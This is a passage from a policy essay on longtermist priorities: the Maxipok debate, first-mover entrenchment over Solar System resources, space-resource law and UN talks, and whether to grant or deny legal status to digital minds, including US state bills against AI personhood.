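*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript *x* stands for the action and 0 for doing nothing. Here the first part is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the world government lowers the expected value by 4. Someone following Maxipok would still choose it, because the rule counts only the first part.

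Ignoring the second part would be reasonable if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, but settling other star systems is one reason to doubt that they are. If groups with different values hold different star systems and can defend them, the future could have almost any value in between, depending on how much each group holds. A change in their shares could then matter a great deal without preventing any catastrophe. This reasoning relies on the conjecture about defence. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a common objection that the effects of most actions "wash out" over long enough periods, with extinction as the exception. The objection would be stronger if star systems often changed hands. Forethought thinks some permanent lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, partly because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely.

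Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on the work, objects that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, and that a counterexample does not refute it because no rule of thumb is right every time. Critics have to show that people would do better in practice by following something else, and he thinks MacAskill and Assadi have not argued for this directly. He also suspects that most lock-ins that predictably steer the long-term future away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. These would already count as existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would try to prevent them. He accepts that dividing the universe between good and bad civilisations could be an exception.

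Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that dividing space could support the rule. If a very large number of groups develop independently, their differences will average out, and the main thing people can influence is whether humanity survives until the division. For example, if each of 10,000 equal groups independently achieved a random share of the possible value, anywhere from 0 to 100%, the average would almost always be within one percentage point of 50%. But the groups might not be independent. If they all descended from two or three powers that settled first, a change in those powers' values could shift the average a lot.

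Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. According to the same discussion, the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a serious objection to trying to steer the future towards particular values, but a much weaker one to a temporary ban on interstellar settlement, because governments could sign a ban while disagreeing completely about what should happen afterwards.

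MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring survival. He gives the example of an 80% chance of survival and a future only 10% as good as it could be. Removing the whole risk would add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. This compares solving each problem completely, so it does not show where an extra year of work would achieve more. MacAskill thinks improving the future is probably the less tractable of the two. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* notes that people concerned with the very long term have shifted their priorities towards improving the future, though fairly little has been written to justify the shift.

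Both sides can accept that some options are not worth keeping. MacAskill's goal is "viatopia", a condition in which society can guide itself towards the best futures, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks it would plausibly include many open possibilities, but also very low existential risk and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Keeping dictatorship possible would not bring society closer to this goal. Keeping options open is a good main aim for interstellar settlement, because delay does little harm and people have a lot to learn. But with a fast-moving threat such as a coup, the same aim could lead people to wait while someone else seizes power and takes the choice away from them.

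### What the other tests add

Trustworthy AI help will probably arrive before anyone can settle another star system, since the first launches would need technology far beyond today's. Most of the research can therefore wait for that help, although the best time to agree on a ban may have passed by then. The subject is neglected, but AI could do much of the missing work. Meanwhile, a few specialists could draft a clause and watch for chances to add it to a treaty.

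If defenders have the advantage, first movers could become entrenched, which makes the problem look more urgent. That entrenchment may begin long before the first interstellar launch. The state or company with the most industry in space would have the best chance of sending probes to other stars, so a contest over resources within the Solar System could decide who can break the ban.

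## Claiming Solar System resources: first-mover entrenchment

Industry in space could begin long before anyone can launch a probe to another star. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever first builds solar collectors and factories in space on a large scale could produce far more than everyone on Earth combined. They could do this without attacking anyone or taking anything that another country was using.

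*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares claiming Solar System resources to the growth of Russia. Russia was a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s, but by 1900 it had increased its territory 50-fold, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. The modern Russian state still owes much of its power to that land, so a temporary lead in technology gave Russia a lasting advantage in resources. Unlike the asteroids, the land was inhabited, and Russia had to conquer the people who lived there.

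Other leads have faded. Britain industrialised first, but Germany and the United States caught up within about a century. To judge whether a first mover would become entrenched, we therefore need to know what makes a lead last.

### When a lead grows by itself

When two countries' economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one keeps its relative lead but doesn't extend it. If one country produces 2 units a year, another produces 1, and both grow at 3% a year, then after a century they produce about 38 and 19. Both are much richer, but the ratio is still 2:1.

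Advanced AI could change this because a country could turn its output into more workers. Today, a country that doubles its output cannot quickly double its workforce. If AI and robots did all the work, it could build more of them, use them to produce more, and build more again. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that growth would then get faster as an economy got larger. A simple equation for this is

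d*Y*/d*t* = 0.1*Y*²,

where *Y* is output and *t* is time in years. The growth rate is 0.1*Y*, so the country producing 2 starts out growing at 20% a year, and the country producing 1 at 10%. If *Y*₀ is the starting output, the solution is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − 0.1*Y*₀*t*).

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
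| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The follower grows along the same curve as the leader, five years behind. It will produce 2 units in year 5, but by then the equation gives the leader infinite output. No real economy can do that, so the equation must stop applying earlier, when the leader runs short of energy or materials or reaches the limits of technology. Before that point, the follower's output can still become insignificant compared with the leader's, even if the follower makes no mistakes.

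A lead grows under any rule that makes larger economies grow proportionally faster, not just the squared one in the equation, and it shrinks if larger economies grow proportionally more slowly. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth significantly, and calls its own conclusions speculative. If growth stays roughly exponential, this argument for a small lead becoming permanent fails.

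### Trade and copying

The equation treats each country as a separate economy, but countries trade. Suppose the leader produces 2 and two rivals produce 1.5 each. If all three are isolated, then after three years the leader produces 5 and each rival about 2.7. If the two rivals trade so freely that they grow as a single economy of 3, they produce 30 between them after three years, six times the leader's output. To outgrow everyone else, a country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of world output.

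The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise that to more than half, citing the Industrial Revolution, when Britain's economic position relative to the rest of the world improved about eightfold. A similar rise would take the ratio of American output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 70% of the world total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

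No country makes everything it needs, and advanced computer chips depend on firms in many countries. A leader that suddenly stopped trading might lose two thirds of its output. However, its rivals would suffer too, and the leader would recover quickly if its economy was then doubling every few months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

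Copying is a bigger obstacle. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy it, steal it or take it apart. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades this way. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's economy grows at 20% a year. The follower's grows at 10% through its own efforts, plus 5 percentage points from copying for each unit by which the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's exceeds 1. At a ratio of 2:1 the follower grows at 15%, so it still falls further behind. At 3:1 it grows at 20% and the ratio stops rising. If the leader kept its secrets well enough to cut the benefit of copying from 5 points to 1, the ratio would settle at 11:1.

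So the outcome depends on how well a leader can prevent copying, and Forethought suspects this would take a large government effort. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. For example, an American AI system might show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to China. The leader would probably have to be very determined to accept those losses, as a group that had seized power or a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian rivals might be.

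A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to become much rarer once AI has replaced the staff who know the secrets. Spies would have no employees to recruit, and more advanced AI would make the leader harder to hack. This is plausible for AI research inside a data centre, but less convincing for robots and other machines that the leader has to sell or use in public.

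Potential members of a bloc also have a reason to hesitate to join. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody is left behind. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together anyway, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off.

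A company could keep secrets more easily than a country, but it would start with much less. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery, facing rivals with $400 trillion. If its machinery doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally thought such short doubling times unlikely and expected closer to a year, but now considers the scenario more plausible. The government would also have to leave the company alone throughout.

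### Why pioneers often lose

Business history gives reason to doubt that whoever moves first stays ahead. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through old publications. Earlier research had relied largely on data from surviving companies, some of which wrongly described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis found that 47% of the true pioneers had failed, and that the average pioneer had about 10% of its market. The companies that led their markets during early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

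Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery explained in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) why moving first can help or hurt a company. A pioneer may gain from experience, customers who find it hard to switch, and taking scarce assets before anyone else. Later entrants can copy the pioneer's work cheaply and avoid its mistakes. They may also adopt a new technology that the pioneer is slow to take up because it has invested so much in the old one.

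The first companies to mine the Moon could easily face these disadvantages. They will pay for failed designs, and competitors will learn from the failures. If early mines are unprofitable or launch costs fall sharply, the second or third company may do better than the first.

But most of the pioneers that Golder and Tellis examined could not stop anyone from entering the market. A company that invents a better razor still leaves rivals free to sell razors to the same customers. A space power that occupies the best sites leaves less for others, and copying erodes an advantage in scarce assets less than any other kind. The business evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that a lead in technology will last, but much less reason to doubt that a lead in resources will.

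### How resources could make a temporary lead permanent

Suppose a country's output equals its technology multiplied by its resources. Two rivals have equal resources on Earth, but the leader's technology is nine times as good, so it produces 90% of their combined output. Eventually the leader runs out of things to discover and the follower catches up. Each then produces half the output if they have only their original resources. But if the leader claimed 90% of the Solar System while it was ahead, it will still produce about 90% of the output, even though their technology is now equal.

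In this example, the claims only preserve a share the leader already had. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the resources in space. That depends heavily on how quickly industry in space can copy itself.

Suppose two powers build identical self-copying factories, which double in number every year until they have used up everything within reach. Both grow at the same exponential rate, so the ratio of their sizes stays fixed. If one started three years earlier, it stays 2³ = 8 times as large and ends up with eight-ninths of the resources, or 89%. If the factories double every three months, the same three years amount to 12 doublings, and the latecomer gets about one part in 4,000. With yearly doubling, a head start of only six months would leave the leader with about 59%. The leader's share depends on the number of doublings in the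 head start, so the same delay reduces the latecomer's share far more when industry grows quickly.

Latecomers would also have to lift everything out of Earth's gravity, while the leader built with material already in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this gives industry already in space the "upper ground".

The simple model leaves out how other states would respond. Nobody could secretly build collectors that caught a large part of the Sun's light, and collectors close to the Sun would shade anything behind them. A state that saw a rival about to become hundreds of times richer might threaten war, attack the first factories or hurry to build its own. The leader might try to reassure other states by promising to respect their sovereignty. Such promises are easier to obtain before anyone knows who the leader will be.

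### A bargain before anyone knows the winner

The suggested deal between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence could also cover space resources. Its appeal depends on how much each country values a larger share.

Suppose one power has a 20% chance of getting everything and its rival has an 80% chance. Let each power's utility (how much it values an outcome) be the square root of its share. The first few per cent are then worth much more than the last few, as they are for a country that mainly wants its people to be safe and prosperous.

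| | Chance of everything | Utility of the gamble | Utility of an equal sure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker power | 20% | 0.2 × √1 = 0.2 | √0.2 = 0.447 |
| Stronger power | 80% | 0.8 × √1 = 0.8 | √0.8 = 0.894 |

Both prefer the division. The weaker power would accept any share above 4%, since √0.04 = 0.2, and the stronger would accept any share above 64%. They could therefore agree to give the weaker power anything between 4% and 36%, depending on how well each negotiates.

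Once everyone knows who has won, the agreement to share no longer insures the winner against losing, and giving away a fifth would lower its utility from 1 to 0.894. The winner may still share out of decency or because the loser has nuclear weapons.

*The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives a general account of this loss. It showed that public information can make everyone worse off in expectation if it arrives before they have shared their risks. Two farmers in different valleys might agree to split their harvests because a flood will ruin one of them and they don't know which. If a perfect forecast reveals which valley will flood before they sign, the farmer in the other valley will refuse. The chance to learn more was a reason to wait on interstellar settlement, but with Solar System resources, learning more removes the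 opportunity to agree on sharing.

The opportunity for a deal also shrinks before it disappears. With square-root utility, a party whose chance of winning is *p* accepts a deal only if its share is at least *p*², and its rival needs at least (1 − *p*)². That leaves 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the total to bargain over, which is 32% at odds of 80 to 20, 9.5% at 95 to 5, and about 2% at 99 to 1. A clear lead in AI could therefore eliminate most of this bargaining range years before anyone builds a factory in space.

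### Reasons the bargain might fail

The result depends on the square root. If a power values each extra per cent equally, a sure 20% is worth the same to it as a 20% chance of everything, and the burden of negotiating is enough to deter it from making a deal. Most people don't value material goods this way, but a movement that wanted to fill as much of space as possible with its own kind of society might, and so might a ruler who cared only about dominating others.

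Even such powers could gain by avoiding a destructive race. If racing wasted a tenth of the resources, the expected shares in the example would fall to 18% and 72%, and a deal to avoid the race could divide the other 10%. This gain also depends on agreeing before they race.

Overconfidence is a more ordinary obstacle to agreement. If both powers have square-root utility and believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 64%, so no division can satisfy them. Two equally confident rivals can agree only if each puts its own chance below about 71%. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying of the AI race that "America is going to win it". A government that believed this would see little reason to agree to a division as insurance against losing, though public statements are not probability estimates.

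The hardest problem is making the winner keep its word. Suppose the weaker power would certainly honour the deal and believes that its rival would do so with probability *k*. If it wins, it keeps 20% as agreed. If it loses, it gets 20% only if the rival is honest. Its expected utility is

0.447 × (0.2 + 0.8*k*),

which is more than the 0.2 it gets from gambling if *k* is above about 0.31. So it doesn't need to trust its rival very much. It needs far more trust if the deal also requires it to slow down its own research, because a broken promise would then leave it worse off than having no deal at all.

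Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) argues that even "dubiously enforceable promises" have some value. For example, the US Congress might pass a law promising other countries a say in how people use AI's benefits, along with a default division of future resources that nobody could change without broad agreement. A later government could repeal the law, but would have to do so openly and against its own officials' expectations. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might eventually enforce such agreements better than any court, but AI capable of this may arrive only when the likely winner is already obvious.

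Shared ownership may be more reliable than a promise, because if several countries jointly build and operate the first large solar arrays, each already has engineers, equipment and access codes in place when disputes begin. Forethought wants to promote such joint projects, and also suggests dividing the Solar System's resources equally among everyone alive, with part kept for future generations. An equal division would be harder to agree on. In the two-power example, the stronger side would have to accept less than the 64% it could get by gambling, so it would agree only if it also cared about fairness.

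### What the law allows

Rival powers have made a bargain like this before. In the Outer Space Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that no state could own the Moon. The treaty opened for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing, when both countries were trying to get there and neither knew which would be first. But they gave up little by agreeing, because nobody could yet make money on the Moon, so the treaty may be weak evidence of how states will behave when they can.

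Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Article I lets everyone explore and use space freely, and describes this as "the province of all mankind". States are also responsible for what their companies do there, and must authorise and supervise them.

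The Outer Space Treaty does not mention mining. On one reading, a company that digs up lunar ice and sells it has appropriated part of the Moon. On another, the ice is like fish in the high seas, which nobody owns until someone catches them. National laws have increasingly followed the second reading. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell resources they recover in space, while disclaiming sovereignty over the places where those resources are found. Luxembourg passed a law on owning space resources in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

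The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, likewise affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around operations, where others are expected to coordinate to avoid harmful interference. The signatories say these zones should be temporary and must respect free access. More than fifty countries have since joined, but China and Russia have not, and the accords are not legally binding.

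Extraction rights and safety zones are sensible for a few small mines, but they could have a very different effect if factories copied themselves. Without claiming any land, a company could extract most of the Moon's accessible ice and surround the best sites with zones that moved as it expanded. The treaty also sets no limit on how much sunlight one operator may collect. Opponents could reasonably argue that use on this scale amounts to appropriation, but no court has clear authority to impose a ruling on a superpower.

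Governments have already tried to postpone the question. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and left its members to set rules for exploiting them when that was about to become feasible. Postponing the details did not make the principle acceptable to the countries best placed to act first. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and fewer than twenty states belong to the agreement today.

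Competition is now most visible at the Moon's south pole, which probably has water ice. The Belfer Center's *new space race* describes the pole as a focus of US-Chinese rivalry and notes that arriving first can bring influence over later access and resource use. A small polar base would not let either country outgrow the rest of the world, but the rules they adopt for it might still apply when much larger projects begin.

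### The talks due to finish in 2027

The United Nations is discussing these rules in its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has 110 member states, according to Adnkronos' *L'Italia confermata alla presidenza del comitato COPUOS delle Nazioni Unite*. A working group is drafting principles for space resources under a five-year plan. Open Lunar's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports broad agreement that the Outer Space Treaty and its ban on appropriation are relevant. This agreement doesn't settle the dispute over mining, because both sides say they accept the ban.

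Progress has been slow. Freeland and Ahmed's 2025 *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles* used one colour for the original text, another for changes made in meetings and a third for proposals that delegates had not yet discussed in detail. The United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of a meeting in April 2026, records that the group had decided to go through the preamble, the definitions and the principles in order. The group's leaders were to send governments a consolidated draft by early September. The group planned up to six further meetings, the first on 24 September, and hoped for consensus by 2027.

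*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* called these years an unusually pressing opportunity because of talk of a major new space treaty, a claim based mostly on private correspondence with senior international officials. The working group's text is a set of recommended principles rather than a treaty, and governments that dislike them can ignore them. But the Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any change, so even weak principles could shape national laws for a long time if nothing replaces them.

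A larger conference might give the principles more weight. The UN's space office (UNOOSA) called 2027 a "pivotal year" in its *UNISPACE IV Non Paper by the Office for Outer Space Affairs*, because its work on resources, lunar activities and the sustainability of spaceflight would come together then. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* tentatively scheduled the conference for July 2027 and listed space resources among the possible topics. But according to UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026), Italy and 30 other countries, not including the United States, China or Russia, were still submitting a paper on the conference's aims, dates and funding in June 2026.

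Delegates also have more immediate worries. WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026) reports that when the United Arab Emirates spoke at the General Assembly in November, it concentrated on debris and on helping satellite operators avoid collisions. It would be hard to persuade the same diplomats to settle who would own an industry that might one day cover much of the Solar System.

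Governments could more easily agree now to reopen the rules if specified events occur. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, suggest restrictions that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such restrictions are easier to accept because they require no sacrifice today, and nobody yet knows whom they would bind. But a 1% threshold could give too little warning. If Earth's economy stayed the same size and the space economy doubled every year, it would take about six and a half years to grow from 1% to equal size. If it doubled every month, it would take less than seven months, which is too short for most governments to negotiate anything. A trigger based on growth rate, or on the first factory able to copy most of itself, would give more warning.

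### How hard a claim would be to undo

Claims within the Solar System are physically much easier to reverse than the settlement of other stars. A signal from Earth reaches Neptune in about four hours. A government could tax a mining company, break it up or transfer its equipment, as governments have done with companies on Earth.

Changing the rules later would also be politically difficult. Amendments to the Outer Space Treaty bind only the states that accept them, so a country that gained from the existing rules could refuse. Any party can also leave the treaty on a year's notice. Investors would demand compensation, and after a few years of rapid growth, whoever owned the resources might be richer than all the governments trying to make them share.

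Satellite positions offer a more encouraging precedent. Countries used to get positions in geostationary orbit, above the equator, largely by arriving first. Those without satellites objected, and in 1988 governments set aside at least one position for every country in certain radio bands. But the first movers kept the positions they already had, and none of them had outgrown the rest of the world. So latecomers can probably win a share of what remains while they still have influence.

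### Whether to work on this now

Researchers at Forethought disagree about whether space governance deserves attention yet. Those who want to start now have proposed an independent institute, a space equivalent of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It would study current issues, such as data centres in orbit, and build expertise for later. It might recommend export controls on self-copying machinery, or laws to break up natural monopolies in space. Forethought estimates that the space industry spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a modest organisation could have some influence.

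The case for starting relies on the entrenchment test and on the argument that the chance to strike a bargain will end early. Its supporters are much less confident about this project than about the others on their list, because space may become important only late in an intelligence explosion. They have begun with a six-month fellowship for three scholars, which they hope will settle some of the main uncertainties.

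*Which questions can't we punt?* lists space governance among the subjects to postpone unless there is a specific reason not to. It expects such questions to come up naturally only after AI has multiplied the world's capacity for strategic research. Its guess is that this capacity will reach 100 times today's level in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. The argument relies on the arrival test and on the version of neglectedness that counts the work AI will do later.

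Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are addressing different questions. The essay's example of a question to postpone is how to divide up galaxies and enforce the division, which hardly anyone on the other side wants to settle now. The essay also allows for some early work on developing concepts, building coalitions and finding out what might happen in space during the middle of the transition. A clause that reopens the rules when space industry starts to grow quickly would fit easily within these exceptions.

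They still disagree about timing. Suppose AI can give excellent advice on space law in year 5, and large-scale industry in space begins in year 8. The research can then wait, according to the arrival test. But if everyone can see by year 4 who will win the AI race, the advice comes a year too late for a bargain between the potential winners. The case for early work is therefore strongest for such agreements and weak for detailed mining rules, which people can improve once they know what the machines look like.

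Even the stronger part of the case depends on three uncertain steps. Growth must speed up with size, or factories must copy themselves so quickly that a short head start is decisive. Other countries must neither copy the technology nor intervene. An agreement from the 2020s must restrain somebody much more powerful than those who wrote it. If the steps were independent and each had an even chance, early work would matter in one case out of eight. Given what is at stake, that would justify a few specialists, but not moving many people away from dangers that are likely to arrive sooner.

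## The legal status of digital minds: decisions that are hard to reopen

The Outer Space Treaty has hardly changed in almost sixty years, although any party may leave it. A reversible rule can last that long if changing it takes more effort, time and consent than anyone can muster. A rule is harder to reopen when changing it requires more of these.

Governments will also have to make rules about digital minds, meaning AI systems or emulated brains that might matter morally. Nobody knows whether any exist yet. A legislature could treat all such systems as property, or it could let some of them own things, make contracts or even vote. It could later repeal any of these rules, but some would be much harder to repeal than others.

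### Reopening cost and irreversibility

A decision can have irreversible effects even if the decision itself is easy to reopen. For example, a legislature could easily repeal a law that allowed the deletion of retired AI models, but repeal would not bring the deleted models back. Conversely, repeal may be able to repair all the damage done by a voting rule in a constitution, but the rule could still remain in force for a century because its opponents never assemble enough votes.

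Reopening cost affects which rule to adopt first. Suppose a wrong rule would cause a loss of 40 if it stayed in force, and people discover soon after adopting it whether it is wrong. They will correct it only if that costs less than the loss, so the expected loss is

probability that the rule is wrong × the smaller of 40 and the reopening cost.

A rule with a 30% chance of being wrong and a loss of 40 if it has to be reopened has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12. A rule with a 40% chance of being wrong and a loss of 5 if it has to be reopened has an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2. The second rule is the better choice here, even though it is more likely to be wrong, because it is easier to correct.

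This assumes that whoever can change the rule cares about the whole loss. With digital minds they may not, because the loss could fall on systems that have no votes or money. Even a decision that is easy to reopen will stand unless somebody with power wants to reopen it. If voters gave the loss of 40 a tenth of its proper weight, they would count it as 4, which is less than the 5 needed to reopen the decision, and would leave the wrong rule in place. The expected loss would then be 0.4 × 40 = 16, which is worse than 12.

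### What makes a rule hard to change

People who profit from a rule will defend it, or demand a high price for giving it up. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament agreed to pay the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Once an industry depends on a rule, its customers, workers and lenders may also resist changing it. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them from breeds that grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s. A legislature that became convinced this was wrong would still have to deal with food prices, farm debts and millions of voters who want cheap chicken.

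Formal requirements can also make a decision harder to reverse. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three quarters of the states, so 13 states can block it. People who grow up with a rule seldom ask whether it is right, and officials write other rules that assume it. Finally, a law often passes when many people care about its subject. Once they have moved on, anyone who wants to repeal it has to win their attention again.

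### What narrow votes reveal about persistence

A law's age doesn't show how much the original decision mattered, because the same law might have passed a few years later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff therefore compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, a method called regression discontinuity design. According to his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), he traced more than 800 U.S. state policies that had been put to close referendums since 1900. He counted a referendum as close if the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Luck largely decides whether a proposal gets 49.9% or 50.1% of the vote, so policies just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be alike.

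Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually passed did so within the first few decades. The pattern was similar across topics, and for policies with large and small effects on public budgets. Freitas-Groff found similar results in smaller samples of foreign referendums and acts of Congress, although proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

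These figures also suggest that defeats are easier to reverse than victories. Nearly 40% of the policies that failed were in force a century later, while only a little over 20% of those that passed were no longer in force. A losing campaign can put its proposal on the next ballot, while opponents of an existing law have to start a new campaign. Declining to legislate therefore seems to leave a question more open than passing a law either way.

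Freitas-Groff thinks loss of attention best explains why policies last. He found no evidence that policies created their own support or that voters came to like them. Repeal was only slightly less common in states that require a supermajority, and that estimate was imprecise. Policies did not last as well when people could expect them to attract more interest later. This is good evidence for one cause of persistence, but it doesn't rule out the others in the case of digital minds. Decisions about their legal status could create a large new industry, as few state referendums have, and could also create voters who can copy themselves, which has no precedent among those referendums.

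### Would old rules survive a decade of upheaval?

The century Freitas-Groff studied included the Depression, two world wars and the spread of computers, and most of the narrowly passed policies survived it. If an intelligence explosion packed a century of change into ten years and eroded old laws to the same degree, narrowly passing a policy at the start would still raise the chance that it was in force at the end by about 40 percentage points. Correction would be harder in some ways, because elections every two years would give voters only five regular chances to change course instead of 50.

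But there are reasons to expect old rules to loosen. AI's legal status may remain a prominent public issue, and Freitas-Groff's results suggest that prominence makes policies less durable. AI could also do much of the drafting and campaigning that makes repeal laborious. Some laws would become obsolete. For example, a statute that assumes a clear line between people and software might have little effect on a person whose brain was partly artificial.

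Other effects of an explosion would make rules last longer. Legislators facing many emergencies may never revisit an old law, even on a subject that interests them. Companies that benefit from the law could become extremely rich within a few years. A government could use AI to enforce a rule without depending on officials who might begin to doubt it. The referendum data therefore makes it reasonable to assume by default that rules will persist, but it can't provide a precise survival rate for the 2030s.

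### Mistaken denial and mistaken generosity

If governments deny digital minds any legal status, companies will come to depend on that decision. They could run enormous numbers of AI systems around the clock, sell their work cheaply, and set prices and staffing on the assumption that nobody will ever have to consider the systems' interests. A later rule requiring rest, wages or consent would threaten these business models. Companies in countries without such a rule could undercut those that followed it, so every government would have a reason not to be the first to adopt one.

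Denying digital minds legal status could also weaken the evidence for granting it later. A developer that profits from treating its systems as tools has a motive to train them to deny having feelings or to say they are content with their work. A legislature that might otherwise consult these statements would then learn very little from them about the systems' real condition. Developers of AI companions have a motive to train them to claim feelings, because customers may prefer a companion that seems to love them, and this would also make the systems' statements less reliable.

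Granting rights could be even harder to undo. Suppose a country has 160 million human voters and gives a vote to every running copy of an AI system. A company starts with 1,000 copies and doubles the number every month. After a little more than 16 months, its 80 million-plus copies make up more than a third of the electorate and can block any repeal that needs a two-thirds majority. A month later they outnumber the human voters. If the company can influence its systems' preferences, it effectively controls their votes.

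Property rights for AI systems would take longer to become entrenched, because copying a system that owns $1 million does not create another $1 million. But the copies could work, save and invest. After some years they might own companies that people relied on, and could hire lawyers and lobbyists to defend their position.

Taking rights back is also morally difficult. Removing them may gravely wrong the systems if they have interests. If the systems have none, people will have given up power for nothing by granting them rights. Legislators who were still unsure which was true would find repeal hard to justify.

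The reopening test therefore gives reason to avoid both mistakes, but it cannot show which is worse. That depends on how likely AI systems are to have interests, how many there will be, and how dangerous it would be to give them power. In a survey reported by The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. That figure is far too high to justify certainty that they never will, but it is also a poor basis for giving them votes.

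Simply waiting also favors leaving AI systems without legal rights. They have none today, and while governments wait, companies can go on building businesses that depend on this.

### The American laws

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and that four states have already enacted them. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties under the law. Corporations have it, so it does not imply consciousness.

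| State | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026, after votes of 26–6 in the Senate and 93–2 in the House |
| Oklahoma | House passed a bill 94–2 in March; it reached the Senate's calendar in April, with no further action recorded by June |
| Ohio | Bill had at least two committee hearings; the committee had not approved it by April |

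Idaho's legislators were thinking mainly about some activists' efforts to give rivers and animals legal rights, and they added AI to the list before ChatGPT existed. According to the Regulatory Review, later bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of 11 excluded categories, which also covers weather and astronomical objects. Legislators in most of these states never debated AI consciousness as a separate subject.

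Some newer bills go further and include a factual claim about AI sentience. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), Ohio's bill would do the same, and would also prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has said that AI will always be non-sentient because only humans are made in God's image. Scientific discoveries are unlikely to change the mind of someone who holds this view for that reason.

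Supporters also have a practical reason, which is liability. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that lawmakers and legal experts fear companies could blame a legally independent AI system for the harm it causes. This is a real danger, particularly if the system has little money to pay damages. But a legislature can make companies liable without declaring anything about consciousness. Ohio's bill already contains separate duties for developers and users, and legislators could keep these while dropping the declaration.

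None of the laws or bills that the Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the science. But they are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal by majority vote, so the Regulatory Review goes too far in concluding that each closes the question permanently. Their immediate effect is also small. AI Frontiers points out that AI systems had no rights in these states before, so the main change is that judges can no longer recognise any.

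Even so, taking that power from courts makes the decision harder to reopen. A judge has to rule on a case even if the subject gets little public attention, while a legislature can ignore the subject for decades. Supporters can fairly answer that elected representatives should decide who counts as a person. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it intrudes on the courts' role. The case was pending in June.

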